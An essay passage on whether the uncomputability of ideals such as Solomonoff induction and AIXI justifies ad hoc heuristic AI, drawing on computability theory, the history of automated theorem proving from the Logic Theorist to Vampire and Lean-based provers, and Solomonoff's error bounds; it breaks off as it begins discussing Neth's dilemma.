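# Whether uncomputable ideals of intelligence justify ad hoc, heuristic AI

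## The argument and the terms it depends on

Researchers in artificial intelligence and related areas of mathematics have exactly defined several ideal methods of reasoning, prediction and decision, and have proved theorems about them, including that no computer can carry them out. Solomonoff induction, for example, predicts the next item in a sequence by weighting every computer program that fits the items so far, with shorter programs counting for more. AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, uses a similar weighted mixture of programs to choose its actions.

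Some people conclude from this that the search for a general method of AI is pointless, and that engineers should build whatever works, one task at a time. We will call this inference the argument from uncomputability. Its strongest form is as follows.

1. No universal solution is computable. (A universal solution is a single procedure that gives the right answer on every problem of some very wide class, such as predicting any sequence that a program can generate.)
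2. Research effort is limited, and whatever goes into a method that cannot run is lost to methods that can.
3. Methods built for a single task do run, and their builders can see whether they work.
4. Therefore the rational way to build AI is to write ad hoc heuristics, task by task.

The argument is persuasive largely because the obstacle is permanent. If a method is merely too slow, researchers can wait for faster hardware or buy it, but no future chip will run an uncomputable procedure. The history of the field also seems to fit the argument. According to *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, heuristic approaches dominated the first fifty years of attempts at general AI. However, premise 1 can mean at least four different things, and the conclusion uses both "ad hoc" and "heuristic", which have different meanings.

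### Programs and the halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows step by step. It can be written as a string of symbols, so one program can serve as the input to another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) recounts that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently formalized this idea in 1936. A problem is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer.

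The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. No program solves it. To prove this, suppose that some program H did. Given the text of a program P and an input, H would always finish, printing "halts" if P stops on that input and "loops" if P runs forever. We could then write another program, D, that takes the text of P and uses H to find out what P does when its input is its own text. If H prints "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H prints "loops", D stops at once.

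If D is run on its own text and stops, then H must have printed "loops". If D runs forever, then H must have printed "halts". H is wrong in both cases, but we assumed that H is never wrong, so H cannot exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

The theorem rules out only a single program that can correctly decide whether any given program halts. Many programs can decide this correctly for some large family of programs. According to *Paradigms for computation*, a forum post, people easily lost sight of such limits on scope, and many took the discovery that no procedure settles all of mathematics to mean that computers cannot do mathematics.

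### Semi-decidable, limit computable, intractable

A yes-or-no question is semi-decidable if a program can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop, is semi-decidable. One can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops, but if it is still running, waiting longer cannot prove that it will never stop.

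A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, though nobody can tell when they have. One example is the lowest price at which a share will ever trade, if the program always guesses the record low so far. Prices move in whole cents and cannot fall below zero, so the record can change only finitely many times. After the last change the guess stays correct, but no trader ever knows that the last change has happened. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the same idea to define learning in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* By his definition, a predictor can learn a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on, even if nobody can say where that point lies.

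Intractable problems are computable, but the computation they require grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. A delivery driver with 20 stops has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders of visiting them. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to check them all, and with one more stop about 1,600 years. Better methods are much faster than checking every order, but no known method is fast enough for every large set of stops.

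### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a low complexity, since a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity near a million bits, because there is no shorter way to produce it than to write it out. In symbols, with U a universal machine (one that can run any program) and |q| the length of a program q, the complexity of x is

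K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x }.

Legg notes that the choice of universal machine matters only up to a fixed constant, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a program of fixed length.

No program computes K. The proof resembles Berry's paradox, which Bédard sets out with the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", which itself describes the number in nineteen syllables. Suppose a program C computed K. A search program could then go through all strings in order, use C to measure each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. The search program consists of C, a few extra lines and the number one million. If C is itself long, one can raise the threshold far above C's length by adding a few digits. The search program is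 then shorter than the threshold, yet it prints a string that no program that short can print.

K is nevertheless limit computable. A procedure can run all short programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. This record improves finitely many times and ends at the true value. But at any point a shorter program may still be running, and because of the halting problem, no general method can rule out that it will print the string. K also can't be computed to within a fixed, known margin of error, because adding the margin to the threshold in the proof above leads to the same contradiction.

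### Who has made the argument

The argument from uncomputability appears mainly in reports by its opponents. In a guest post, *Computability in Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter lists "unconvincing arguments" he has heard for treating computation as the central question of AI. They include the claims that AI belongs to computer science, which is about efficient algorithms, and that formalizing intelligence without searching for efficient programs would give useless results. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) records the incomputability of AIXI as an early criticism. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian write that system-builders often ignore theory, "being forced to rely on trial-and-error engineering", which is more a habit than an argument. They attribute this habit to slowness, since a chess program that reasons its way to the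 right move may take 10^50 times too long.

Named writers who assert a single premise of the argument are easier to find. In a 2013 blog post, the statistician Olle Häggström complained that advocates of Solomonoff prediction should have admitted early on that their procedure is uncomputable and hence impossible in any natural environment. He added that discussing a hypothetical machine that runs it is meaningful. Legg calls incomputability the "critical flaw" of Solomonoff's model, and then investigates what computable predictors can do. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, do make a sweeping claim, that human-level machine intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. But they base it on the impossibility of modelling complex systems such as the brain, and their claim is about what machines can become, not how to build them.

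Of the works with a named author, David Chapman's *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985) comes closest to making this argument. Chapman, then at MIT, worked on planning programs, which look for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a set of goals. He proved that his planner, TWEAK, finds a solution whenever one exists. On some problems without a solution, however, it runs forever. In his example, an action can achieve each of two goals only while the other is unmet, and TWEAK builds longer and longer chains of actions that alternate between them. He also showed that no planner design could fix this. Any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can be translated into a planning problem that has a solution exactly when the machine halts, so a planner that could always correctly determine whether a solution exists would solve the halting problem.

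For planners with a richer and more realistic description of actions, Chapman proved that even checking whether a fact holds at a given point in a partly ordered plan is NP-hard. As far as anyone knows, this means the computing time grows extremely fast in the worst cases. He saw three options, which were to hope that the cases met in practice are easy, accept plans that sometimes fail, or give up generality. He could easily find an efficient check for each specific domain he examined, but the checks differed so much that he wondered whether to abandon general-purpose planning. He preferred a middle course that relied on patterns found in many domains, such as a resource that some actions use up and others require. He guessed that a planner with efficient checks for a few dozen of these patterns might cover most domains of interest.

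So even Chapman stopped short of the full conclusion, and his argument rests on both theoretical and practical premises. The translation from Turing machines needs an infinite supply of objects to stand for the machine's tape. With finitely many objects there are finitely many situations, so a program can in principle search them all, and the obstacle becomes the amount of computation required. His later experience counts against the practical half of the argument too. He and his colleague Phil Agre later built systems that acted without formal plans, based on the view that plans are not necessary for activity, which Chapman dates to 1985 in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. They had to program these systems by hand, and he told the magazine Nautilus, in *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can’t Dance* (2016), that this seemed infeasible for anything harder than a video game.

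### Four readings of the first premise

"No universal solution is computable" can mean any of four things, and each requires a different additional premise to justify ad hoc engineering.

| Reading | Extra premise the conclusion needs |
|---|---|
| (1) No program computes the exact ideal | An ideal that cannot run is no help in designing things that do |
| (2) No computable method succeeds on every computable problem | A general method is worth having only if it never fails |
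| (3) No program approximates the ideal with a known error | An approximation of unknown quality is worse than a method that ignores the ideal |
| (4) A general method is computable but unaffordable | No affordable method of wide scope exists |

Reading (1) is a theorem about AIXI, and Hutter himself calls it the model's major drawback. He cites minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best, against the extra premise. Nobody can follow minimax to the end of a chess game, yet he says most practical game programs derive from it. The example is good evidence that an ideal can guide builders who cannot run it. But exact minimax for chess is an enormous but finite calculation, so the example does not show that an uncomputable ideal can also guide them.

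Reading (2) has a proof as short as that of the halting theorem. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can construct a sequence whose first bit is the opposite of the program's first guess, whose second bit is the opposite of its guess after seeing the first, and so on. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and Legg uses it to show that every computable predictor fails completely on at least one computable sequence. That includes every ad hoc predictor, so the result cannot favour one over a general method. Popular writing often cites a different theorem. Mind Matters (2021) uses the "no free lunch" results of David Wolpert and William Macready to show that no optimization algorithm is universally good. Those results give equal weight to all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to exploit, but engineers do not meet problems in that proportion.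 *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a better case for specialization with the example of Google's self-driving car, which would beat Hutter's universal agent on the road because it starts with knowledge of our environment. That is a reason to supply a system with knowledge, which can be done with a general method too.

The dispute over reading (3) came up in the replies to *Computability in Artificial Intelligence*. A commenter objected that computational compromises can degrade the performance of an AIXI-like agent by "essentially arbitrary and uncontrolled amounts". Hutter answered that the same is true of chess programs that truncate minimax, and that they work. The objection is serious because a designer with no bound on the error can only tell a good approximation from a bad one by trying it, but ad hoc methods have no bound either. A later comment in the same exchange instead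 recommended choosing a realistic set of strategies and designing an algorithm that provably competes with the best of them.

Under reading (4), the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Hutter's bounded version of AIXI does at least as well as any agent limited to time t and program length l, but its own computing time is on the order of t · 2^l. For programs of only 100 bits, the factor 2^l is already about 10^30. The extra premise is the most plausible of the four, because so many general methods have required too much computation to be practical, but it needs evidence in each case. Two papers respond to this kind of obstacle by giving up full generality while keeping a theoretical approach. Bylander (1994) responded to the intractability of planning by looking for restricted classes of planning problem in which every instance can be solved efficiently. *The General Theory of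 General Intelligence* (2021) recommends replacing AIXI's brute-force search with a heuristic search suited to the goals and environments that real agents face, and then studying those environments mathematically.

### Heuristics and ad hoc methods

A heuristic is a rule that often helps to find a good answer but doesn't guarantee one. An ad hoc method is built for one task and justified only by working on that task. HACKER, a planning program for toy blocks that Gerald Sussman wrote in 1973, contained a clear example of an ad hoc method. When two steps of a plan undid each other, a special routine replaced both with a single step. Chapman reports that, in practice, the routine seems to have handled only pairs of steps that made room for two blocks on top of a third.

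Other heuristics come with a theory. A* is a search procedure that looks for the cheapest route to a goal, using an estimate of the remaining cost to decide where to look next. If the estimate is never too high, A* is certain to return a cheapest route whenever one exists. Researchers call such an estimate admissible. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, give an example for a lift that carries passengers between floors:

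estimate = 2W + R + F

Here W is the number of passengers waiting, R the number riding, and F the number of other floors that the lift must still visit. Each waiting passenger must still board and leave, each rider must still leave, and each floor needs at least one trip. No action lowers the sum by more than one, and the sum is zero at the goal, so it never exceeds the number of actions left. If two passengers want to swap floors, the lift has to visit one of the floors twice, and the estimate is one too low. Even when the estimate is inexact, the plan that A* finds with it is provably the shortest.

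This heuristic works only for lifts, but it is not ad hoc, because the proof covers every lift problem that meets its stated assumptions, including problems far larger than anyone has tried. Premise 3 therefore supports building for single tasks, but gives no reason to do so without theory. In LeanPlan, a language model writes both the heuristic and the proof, and a small independent program checks the proof. With these heuristics, Pereira and colleagues solved 281 of 900 competition problems, while Scorpion, a leading general-purpose planner, solved 221. The proof guarantees that any answer found will be optimal, but not that the planner will find one in time, and more than two thirds of the problems stayed unsolved.

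## Theorem proving where no decision procedure exists

Automated theorem proving is a good first test of the argument from uncomputability, because researchers knew from the start that no program could decide the validity of every statement of first-order logic. Church and Turing had independently proved this in 1936. Twenty years later Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program that proved theorems, and they used it to argue for heuristics.

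### What Church and Turing ruled out

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects and the relations between them, with symbols for "not", "and", "or", "if", "every" and "some". A statement is valid if it is true whatever objects and relations it is about. "If somebody admires everybody, then everybody has an admirer" is valid. "If everybody admires somebody, then somebody admires everybody" is not, because there might be several people who each admire only themselves. Davis (2001) points out in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* that, with suitable axioms, all mathematical reasoning can be expressed in first-order logic. A program that could decide whether any given statement is valid would therefore come close to a universal method for mathematics.

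No program can decide whether any given first-order statement is valid, because such a program would solve the halting problem. For any program, one can write a first-order statement meaning "if a machine starts in this state and follows these rules, it eventually stops", which is valid exactly when the program halts.

A program can still confirm any valid statement. Kurt Gödel had shown by 1930 that every valid statement has a finite proof, and checking a proof is mechanical. A program can therefore generate possible proofs, shortest first, and check each one until it finds one that proves the statement. If the statement is not valid, the search may never end, so validity is only semi-decidable.

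The logician Hao Wang gave an example with the same form as the second statement about admiration. His *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) describes a general procedure that puts longer and longer terms in place of the variables and looks for a combination that makes the statement true by its form alone. A person can see after a few attempts that no combination will work in his example, but the procedure keeps trying them forever.

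Wang did not think this limit mattered much in practice. Nobody sets out to settle every question in a field, he argued, and a systematic search for a proof of a known theorem is bound to end. He added that a question in an undecidable field is often easier to settle than one in a decidable field. Davis had already seen how hard decidable problems can be. In 1954 he programmed Presburger's 1929 method for deciding any statement about the addition of whole numbers. He recalled that the program's "great triumph" was proving that the sum of two even numbers is even. The method's running time is now known to grow faster than exponentially.

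### The Logic Theorist

*The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) described the Logic Theorist, a program that relied on heuristics like those people use, rather than the systematic algorithms of ordinary computing. The program worked in propositional logic, which has "not", "and", "or" and "if" but no "every" or "some". Its task was to prove theorems from chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

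The Logic Theorist searched backwards from its goal, the theorem it had to prove. It first tried to obtain the goal by substituting expressions for the variables in an axiom or an earlier theorem. If that failed, it looked for an axiom or earlier theorem of the form "if A then B" in which B matched the goal, and A became the new goal. It could also chain implications. To prove "if A then C", it could take a known theorem "if A then B" and try to prove "if B then C".

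Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, reproduce a run of a 1963 version of the program on theorem 2.55:

if not p, then (if p or q, then q).

An earlier theorem in the book is "if a or b, then (if not a, then b)". Its second half matches the goal when a is p and b is "if p or q, then q". The program therefore needed to prove only the first half, "p or (if p or q, then q)". This was already theorem 2.25 in the book, so the proof was complete.

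*Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1957) reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. For each theorem, the program could use all the earlier ones, including those it had failed to prove. Most of the 14 failures came from limits on time or memory, but the researchers knew that the program could not prove one of the 14 however long it ran.

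Moews and Shrager recently ran the original 1956 version, which people had until then only carried out by hand, and it proved 40 of the 52. They first had to repair the published code. One routine, for example, kept replacing a variable with an expression that contained the same variable, so it never finished. The 1963 version found 33 correct proofs and two doubtful ones. These reruns make the original score credible but do not replicate it exactly, because Newell, Shaw and Simon do not seem to have stated their time and memory limits.

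Newell, Shaw and Simon compared their program, the Logic Theorist, with what they called the British Museum algorithm, which generates all possible proofs until one ends in the desired theorem. They estimated that automatic procedures of this kind would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45, "if neither p nor q is true, then p is not true", which the Logic Theorist proved in 12 minutes.

But propositional logic is decidable, so uncomputability cannot have been the reason for these heuristics. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the letters in a statement, and the statement is a theorem exactly when it is true in every row. Theorem 2.45 has two letters, so its table has four rows. Newell, Shaw and Simon set truth tables aside because a table is not a proof in the style of *Principia*. But according to Davis, Emil Post had in effect shown in 1921 how to convert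 a truth table into such a proof, and the three men seem not to have known this.

Their actual reasons were the amount of computation exhaustive search requires and an interest in human thought. Davis stresses that they saw the program as a step towards a theory of problem-solving. A fast method that no person would use would not have contributed to such a theory.

### Wang's programs

In the summer of 1958 Wang wrote three programs for an IBM 704 computer. The first takes apart any propositional statement and always finishes with a proof or a disproof. Suppose, for example, that theorem 2.45, "if neither p nor q is true, then p is not true", were false. Then "neither p nor q is true" would hold, so p would be false. But "p is not true" would fail, so p would also be true, which is impossible. Read in reverse, these steps are a proof of the theorem.

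| Task | Logic Theorist | Wang's first program |
|---|---|---|
| First 52 theorems of chapter two | 38 proved | All proved in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Gave up after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |

The two programs ran on different computers, so the times are not strictly comparable, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Wang's program proved about 220 theorems from the first five chapters in 37 minutes. It spent less than 3 of those minutes calculating and the rest reading cards and printing.

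His second program generated statements and tried to pick out interesting theorems. It tested about 14,000 statements an hour and kept about 1,000 theorems, far too many of them trivial.

The third program, for first-order logic, proved 139 of the 158 theorems in the next five chapters in about an hour. Wang traced 12 failures to defects he could easily correct, and the other seven needed a simple rewriting step he had left out. The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* reported that a later run on IBM's Stretch computer proved 376 theorems in nine minutes.

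Wang was surprised to find that, although first-order logic as a whole is undecidable, all 158 first-order theorems in this part of a famous book belong to a class with a simple decision method. Each can be rewritten so that every "for all" comes before any "there exists". These were elementary theorems, though, and we can infer little from them about harder mathematics.

Wang accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of arguing for heuristics by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm. He complained that "heuristic" often meant only a partial method with no guarantee, and suggested the word "strategy" instead. He wanted to postpone the debate until researchers met a realistic problem with no efficient general algorithm. Davis thinks the criticism was partly fair, because Newell, Shaw and Simon had given the impression that the British Museum algorithm was the only alternative to their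 own. But he also thinks Wang did not quite understand that they were not trying to build an efficient prover.

Wang's method could also be very slow. Each "if and only if" in a statement can double the length of the proof, and a theorem with 13 of them took about 16,000 lines and nearly half an hour of computing. No known method is fast on every propositional statement, so heuristics can be useful even where a decision procedure exists.

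Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Machine, which he described in 1959, is a better example of this than the Logic Theorist. Alfred Tarski had found a decision procedure that covers elementary plane geometry, but it was also far too slow to use. Gelernter's program worked backwards from the goal and used coordinates to simulate a carefully drawn diagram. It used angles or line segments that looked equal in the diagram as hints about what to try to prove. These hints are specific to geometry, so a method built for one domain did what the general method could not.

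### Resolution

The first programs for proving theorems in general first-order logic, including Paul Gilmore's of 1960, substituted terms for variables without guidance and could prove only the simplest theorems. Dag Prawitz improved on this by leaving variables open until the proof required a particular term. In 1965 J. A. Robinson combined this idea with resolution, a single inference rule that is sufficient for all of first-order logic.

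Resolution works by refutation. To show that a conclusion follows from some premises, the program adds the denial of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. It first rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". The resolution rule applies when one clause contains a claim and another contains its denial, if necessary after replacing variables with suitable terms. The program strikes out the claim and the denial and combines what is left into a new clause. If nothing is left, it has found a contradiction.

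Suppose that a genetic variant passes only from mother to child, so the mother of every carrier is also a carrier. Ann is a carrier, and we want to prove that her maternal grandmother is one too. With C(x) for "x is a carrier" and m(x) for "the mother of x", the clauses are:

1. not C(x), or C(m(x))
2. C(Ann)
3. not C(m(m(Ann))), the denial of the conclusion

The refutation takes three steps:

4. C(m(Ann)), from 1 and 2, with Ann for x
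5. C(m(m(Ann))), from 1 and 4, with m(Ann) for x
6. a contradiction, from 3 and 5

Resolution is complete, so if a set of clauses is contradictory, some finite series of resolution steps will expose the contradiction. Completeness does not limit the number of steps, or guarantee that the search will stop if there is no contradiction. If we replace clause 3 with "not C(Bob)" to try to prove that Bob is a carrier, nothing in the premises connects Bob to Ann. But the program can keep deriving that Ann's great-grandmother is a carrier, then her great-great-grandmother, and so on forever.

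Davis writes that plain resolution could easily produce many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof, even when one existed. Researchers therefore looked for rules about which clauses to resolve first. One early strategy, unit preference, favours clauses with a single alternative, because resolving with them gives shorter results. Another, set of support, requires every step to use the denied conclusion or something already derived from it.

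With set of support, the program answers the question about Bob immediately. "Not C(Bob)" cannot be resolved with clause 2, which is about Ann, or with clause 1, because "Bob" is a name and does not match "the mother of x". There are no steps to take, so the program stops. Set of support is complete as long as the premises do not contradict each other, so running out of steps proves that the conclusion does not follow. Without this rule for guiding the search, the computation would never end. No strategy can give such a proof for every invalid statement, since that would contradict Church and Turing. Set of support also makes the search run backwards from the goal, as the Logic Theorist's did.

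### The revolt against uniform procedures

Around 1970 several researchers at MIT, including Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert, Carl Hewitt and Terry Winograd, turned against resolution and what they called uniform proof procedures. A uniform procedure treats all clauses alike, whatever they are about. The critics objected that people also know when a fact is worth using, and that a list of clauses had no place for that knowledge. A prover given a thousand facts about toy blocks and one question about a pyramid might spend most of its time on irrelevant combinations of facts.

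Hewitt designed the programming language PLANNER to solve this problem. It let a programmer write the rule about carriers as an instruction, such as "to show that a person's mother is a carrier, try to show that the person is a carrier". Winograd used a version of PLANNER in SHRDLU, a program that discussed and moved simulated blocks. Sussman, who later wrote HACKER, worked on that version. Chapman's doubts about general-purpose planning belong to the same MIT tradition.

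The critics were right that the provers of the time could not cope with large collections of facts. But their objection was about computing resources, and it would have applied equally if first-order logic had been decidable. It could also be met without giving up logic. Robert Kowalski showed that, under a restricted form of resolution, a clause can serve as an instruction of the kind PLANNER used. Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille built the programming language Prolog on this idea in the early 1970s. Prolog pursues one line of search to the end before trying another, so it can miss a proof by following an endless line. Its designers gave up completeness for speed, but the language could still be used for any subject that a programmer could describe in suitable clauses.

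### Heuristics inside a complete procedure

Modern provers such as Vampire and E use superposition, a descendant of resolution with special rules for equations. Both keep a set of processed clauses and a set of waiting clauses. They repeatedly choose a waiting clause, combine it with the processed clauses in every way the rules allow, discard redundant results, and add the rest to the waiting set.

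Theorem provers use heuristics to decide which clause to process next. Short clauses usually go first, because the search ends when the program derives an empty clause. But if the program always chose the shortest clause, it might never reach a long one that the proof requires. The standard remedy is to choose the oldest unprocessed clause every few turns. The program then reaches every clause eventually, so the completeness theorem still applies, and a bad heuristic can delay a proof enormously but cannot prevent it.

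Theorem provers sometimes give up completeness to find proofs faster. A guarantee of finding a proof given unlimited time is of little use to someone who needs an answer in two minutes, so Vampire can try a series of different strategies for a short time each, including some incomplete ones. But all of them use sound rules, so a heuristic cannot make a false statement provable.

The main public comparison of such programs is an annual contest. According to CASC's *The CADE ATP System Competition* (2026), it scores fully automatic provers on how many problems they solve within a time limit and how quickly, and a panel of non-competing researchers oversees it. This year's contest was in Lisbon on 27 July. FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) reports that Vampire won every theorem-proving category, but it gives no scores, and FORSYTE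 is one of the groups that develop Vampire.

CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025) describes Vampire as the first system to win all eight divisions. CIIRC CTU is the institute of Vampire's lead developer, but TPTP, the site of the problem library that the contest uses, publishes the official 2025 scores. In the category for problems in a richer logic that can also make general statements about properties, Vampire 5.0 solved 87 of 100 problems and E solved 68. The previous version of Vampire solved 88, so a year of development brought no improvement there.

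Sutcliffe's *CASC-J13* lists a division of the contest for statements that do not follow from their axioms, alongside the divisions for theorems. Church and Turing proved that no program can identify all such statements. A prover can identify many of them by finding a counterexample, such as a small group of people who each admire only themselves, or by running out of new steps to take, as with Bob.

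So the history of theorem proving supports premise 2 of the argument from uncomputability better than its conclusion. Unguided general search did produce little, and resolution became useful only with heuristics to direct it. But the heuristics that lasted were ways of guiding a general method, and the same prover can work on set theory, number theory and the correctness of software without being rebuilt for each. The field also uses specialized methods. Solvers for software verification, for example, contain procedures that handle arithmetic much faster than general search does. But those procedures have their own correctness proofs, and the solvers combine them by a general scheme, so they are not ad hoc.

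### Learned provers and Lean

In recent years, researchers have begun to train the part of a prover that selects the next step to try. Many of their systems write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose kernel, a small program, checks every step. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a neural network proposes a step, and Lean carries it out and returns what remains to be proved. The system searches through many such steps and learns from the proofs it completes.

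At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. It took up to three days on a problem, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the contest's rules. In 2025, the companies Harmonic and ByteDance each reported that their systems, Aristotle and Seed-Prover, had proved five of that year's six problems in Lean.

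These results are easier to verify than most claims about AI, because anyone with the proof file can run the kernel on it without trusting the network or its makers. But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians intended. In late 2025, Aristotle proved a version of problem 124 in an online catalogue of Paul Erdős's questions. The proof was correct, but that version was easier than the one Erdős and his co-authors had posed in a 1996 paper.

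LeanPlan relies on the same kind of check for its planning heuristics. A learned prover usually has no completeness theorem, unlike Vampire's basic procedure, so its makers have to test it to find out how much it can prove. It resembles the Logic Theorist in that respect, but it gets its heuristics from training on a very wide range of mathematics, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon chose theirs by hand and tried them on one chapter of one book.

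### Proving that programs stop

The halting problem itself has led to useful general tools. In 2006 Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko presented Terminator, a program that tries to prove that other programs always finish. They tested it on Windows device drivers, the programs the operating system uses to control hardware such as printers. A driver that never returns control can freeze the whole computer.

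The simplest way to prove that a loop ends is to find a whole number that falls on every round and cannot go below zero. Often no single obvious quantity does this. For example, a loop might run while x and y are both positive whole numbers, and on each round either lower x by one and reset y to any value, or lower y by one and leave x alone. Neither x nor y falls on every round. But over any stretch of one or more rounds, x ends lower than it started if it fell at all, and otherwise y does. This is enough to prove that the loop ends, because Podelski and Rybalchenko showed in 2004 that a program must stop if every stretch of a run lowers at least one quantity from a fixed finite list and none of those quantities can fall forever.

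Terminator starts with a candidate list of quantities and searches for a stretch of the program's execution over which none of them falls. If it finds one, it looks for a new quantity that does fall over that stretch, adds it to the list and tries again. If no such stretch remains, the program is certain to terminate. The choice of quantities is heuristic, but the theorem holds for any program, and the tool could handle drivers with more than 20,000 lines of code. Since the halting problem is undecidable, Terminator must fail on some programs. It may then run forever or report a possible endless loop that can never occur, and a programmer has to examine the code by hand.

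## Whether Solomonoff induction and AIXI can guide practice

A simple program can check a theorem prover's proof, but forecasts have no such check, because infinitely many rules fit any finite record of the past and disagree about what comes next. Solomonoff induction is a general method of weighing these rules, and AIXI extends it from prediction to action. The argument from uncomputability applies more directly to Solomonoff induction and AIXI than to theorem proving, because neither can be run, while a complete theorem prover at least can.

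### Solomonoff's mixture

Ray Solomonoff published his theory of prediction in 1964. Imagine a universal machine U that reads its program from a series of coin tosses. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program p of length |p| is 2^(−|p|), so short programs are much more likely than long ones. Solomonoff's mixture M gives each string x the total chance that the machine's output begins with x:

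M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that make U print a string beginning with x.

(The sum excludes any string that extends a program already in it.) The probability that 1 is the next bit after the string x is M(x1) / M(x).

Suppose that a machine had only four programs:

| Program | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 forever | 3 bits | 8/64 |
| B: alternate 0 and 1, starting with 0 | 4 bits | 4/64 |
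| C: print four 0s, then 1 forever | 6 bits | 1/64 |
| D: print 1 forever | 3 bits | 8/64 |

A first bit of 0 eliminates D, leaving A, B and C with weights in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1. A and C both predict another 0, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 9/13, or 69%. A second 0 eliminates B. A and C then agree until four 0s have appeared, when A predicts another 0 and C predicts 1. The mixture then gives 0 a probability of 8/9.

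A real universal machine has infinitely many programs. Some contain a copy of the data so far, followed by an arbitrary continuation. These programs always fit the data, but they are long, so they have little influence on the prediction once a shorter program also fits.

### The bound on its errors

Suppose the shortest program for the true sequence has K bits. This program always matches the data, so the mixture M never assigns the true sequence so far a probability below 2^(−K). Each time M assigns the true next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 or less, so this can happen at most K times. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, M makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

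Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, uses similar reasoning to derive a bound on the total squared error:

Σ (1 − M(true next bit | bits so far))² ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K

For a 1,000-bit program, the right-hand side is about 347. The sum covers infinitely many predictions but is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for random sequences, such as the throws of a loaded die, as long as some program can compute the true probabilities. K is then the length of the shortest such program. Hutter compares the mixture with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and still expects to make L errors, because the sequence is random. The mixture expects to make at most

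2 · ln 2 · K + 2 · √(L · ln 2 · K)

more. With K = 1,000 and L = 1,000,000, this is about 54,000 extra errors, or roughly 5%.

These guarantees assume only that the source is computable, but they limit the total number of errors, not when the errors occur. The first bound is no help to a forecaster with 200 observations from a source with K = 1,000, because it would allow a mistake every time.

### Why it can be approached but not computed

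*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approximate M(x) from below. A computer runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never exceeds M(x) and eventually gets as close to it as one likes, but, as with Kolmogorov complexity, nobody can tell how close it is at any given moment. No method can compute M exactly, because one could then compute a sequence that always contradicts M's predictions, and the error bound rules that out.

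Predictions are only limit computable, which makes them harder to approximate than M itself. A prediction divides one running total by another, so the estimate can rise or fall. In the example with four programs, suppose A is very slow and only C has finished printing four 0s. The estimated chance of a fifth 0 is then zero, but it jumps to 8/9 when A catches up.

Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than one. Dividing both by their sum solves this, and the result is still limit computable. Leike and Hutter proved that if these programs are removed instead, the resulting mixture is not even limit computable for some reference machines. Removing them requires distinguishing programs that will never print again from those that are merely slow.

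Solomonoff defended his method's uncomputability as necessary for completeness, since every computable predictor misses some computable pattern. In 1997 he wrote that his method could still serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. That completeness requires uncomputability is a theorem, but it does not help anyone who has to run an approximation. The approximation is computable, so it lacks the completeness that was supposed to justify using an uncomputable method.

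### Neth's dilemma

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) uses this difficulty to argue against using the theory as a foundation for science or AI. It starts from two familiar problems, each with a standard reply.

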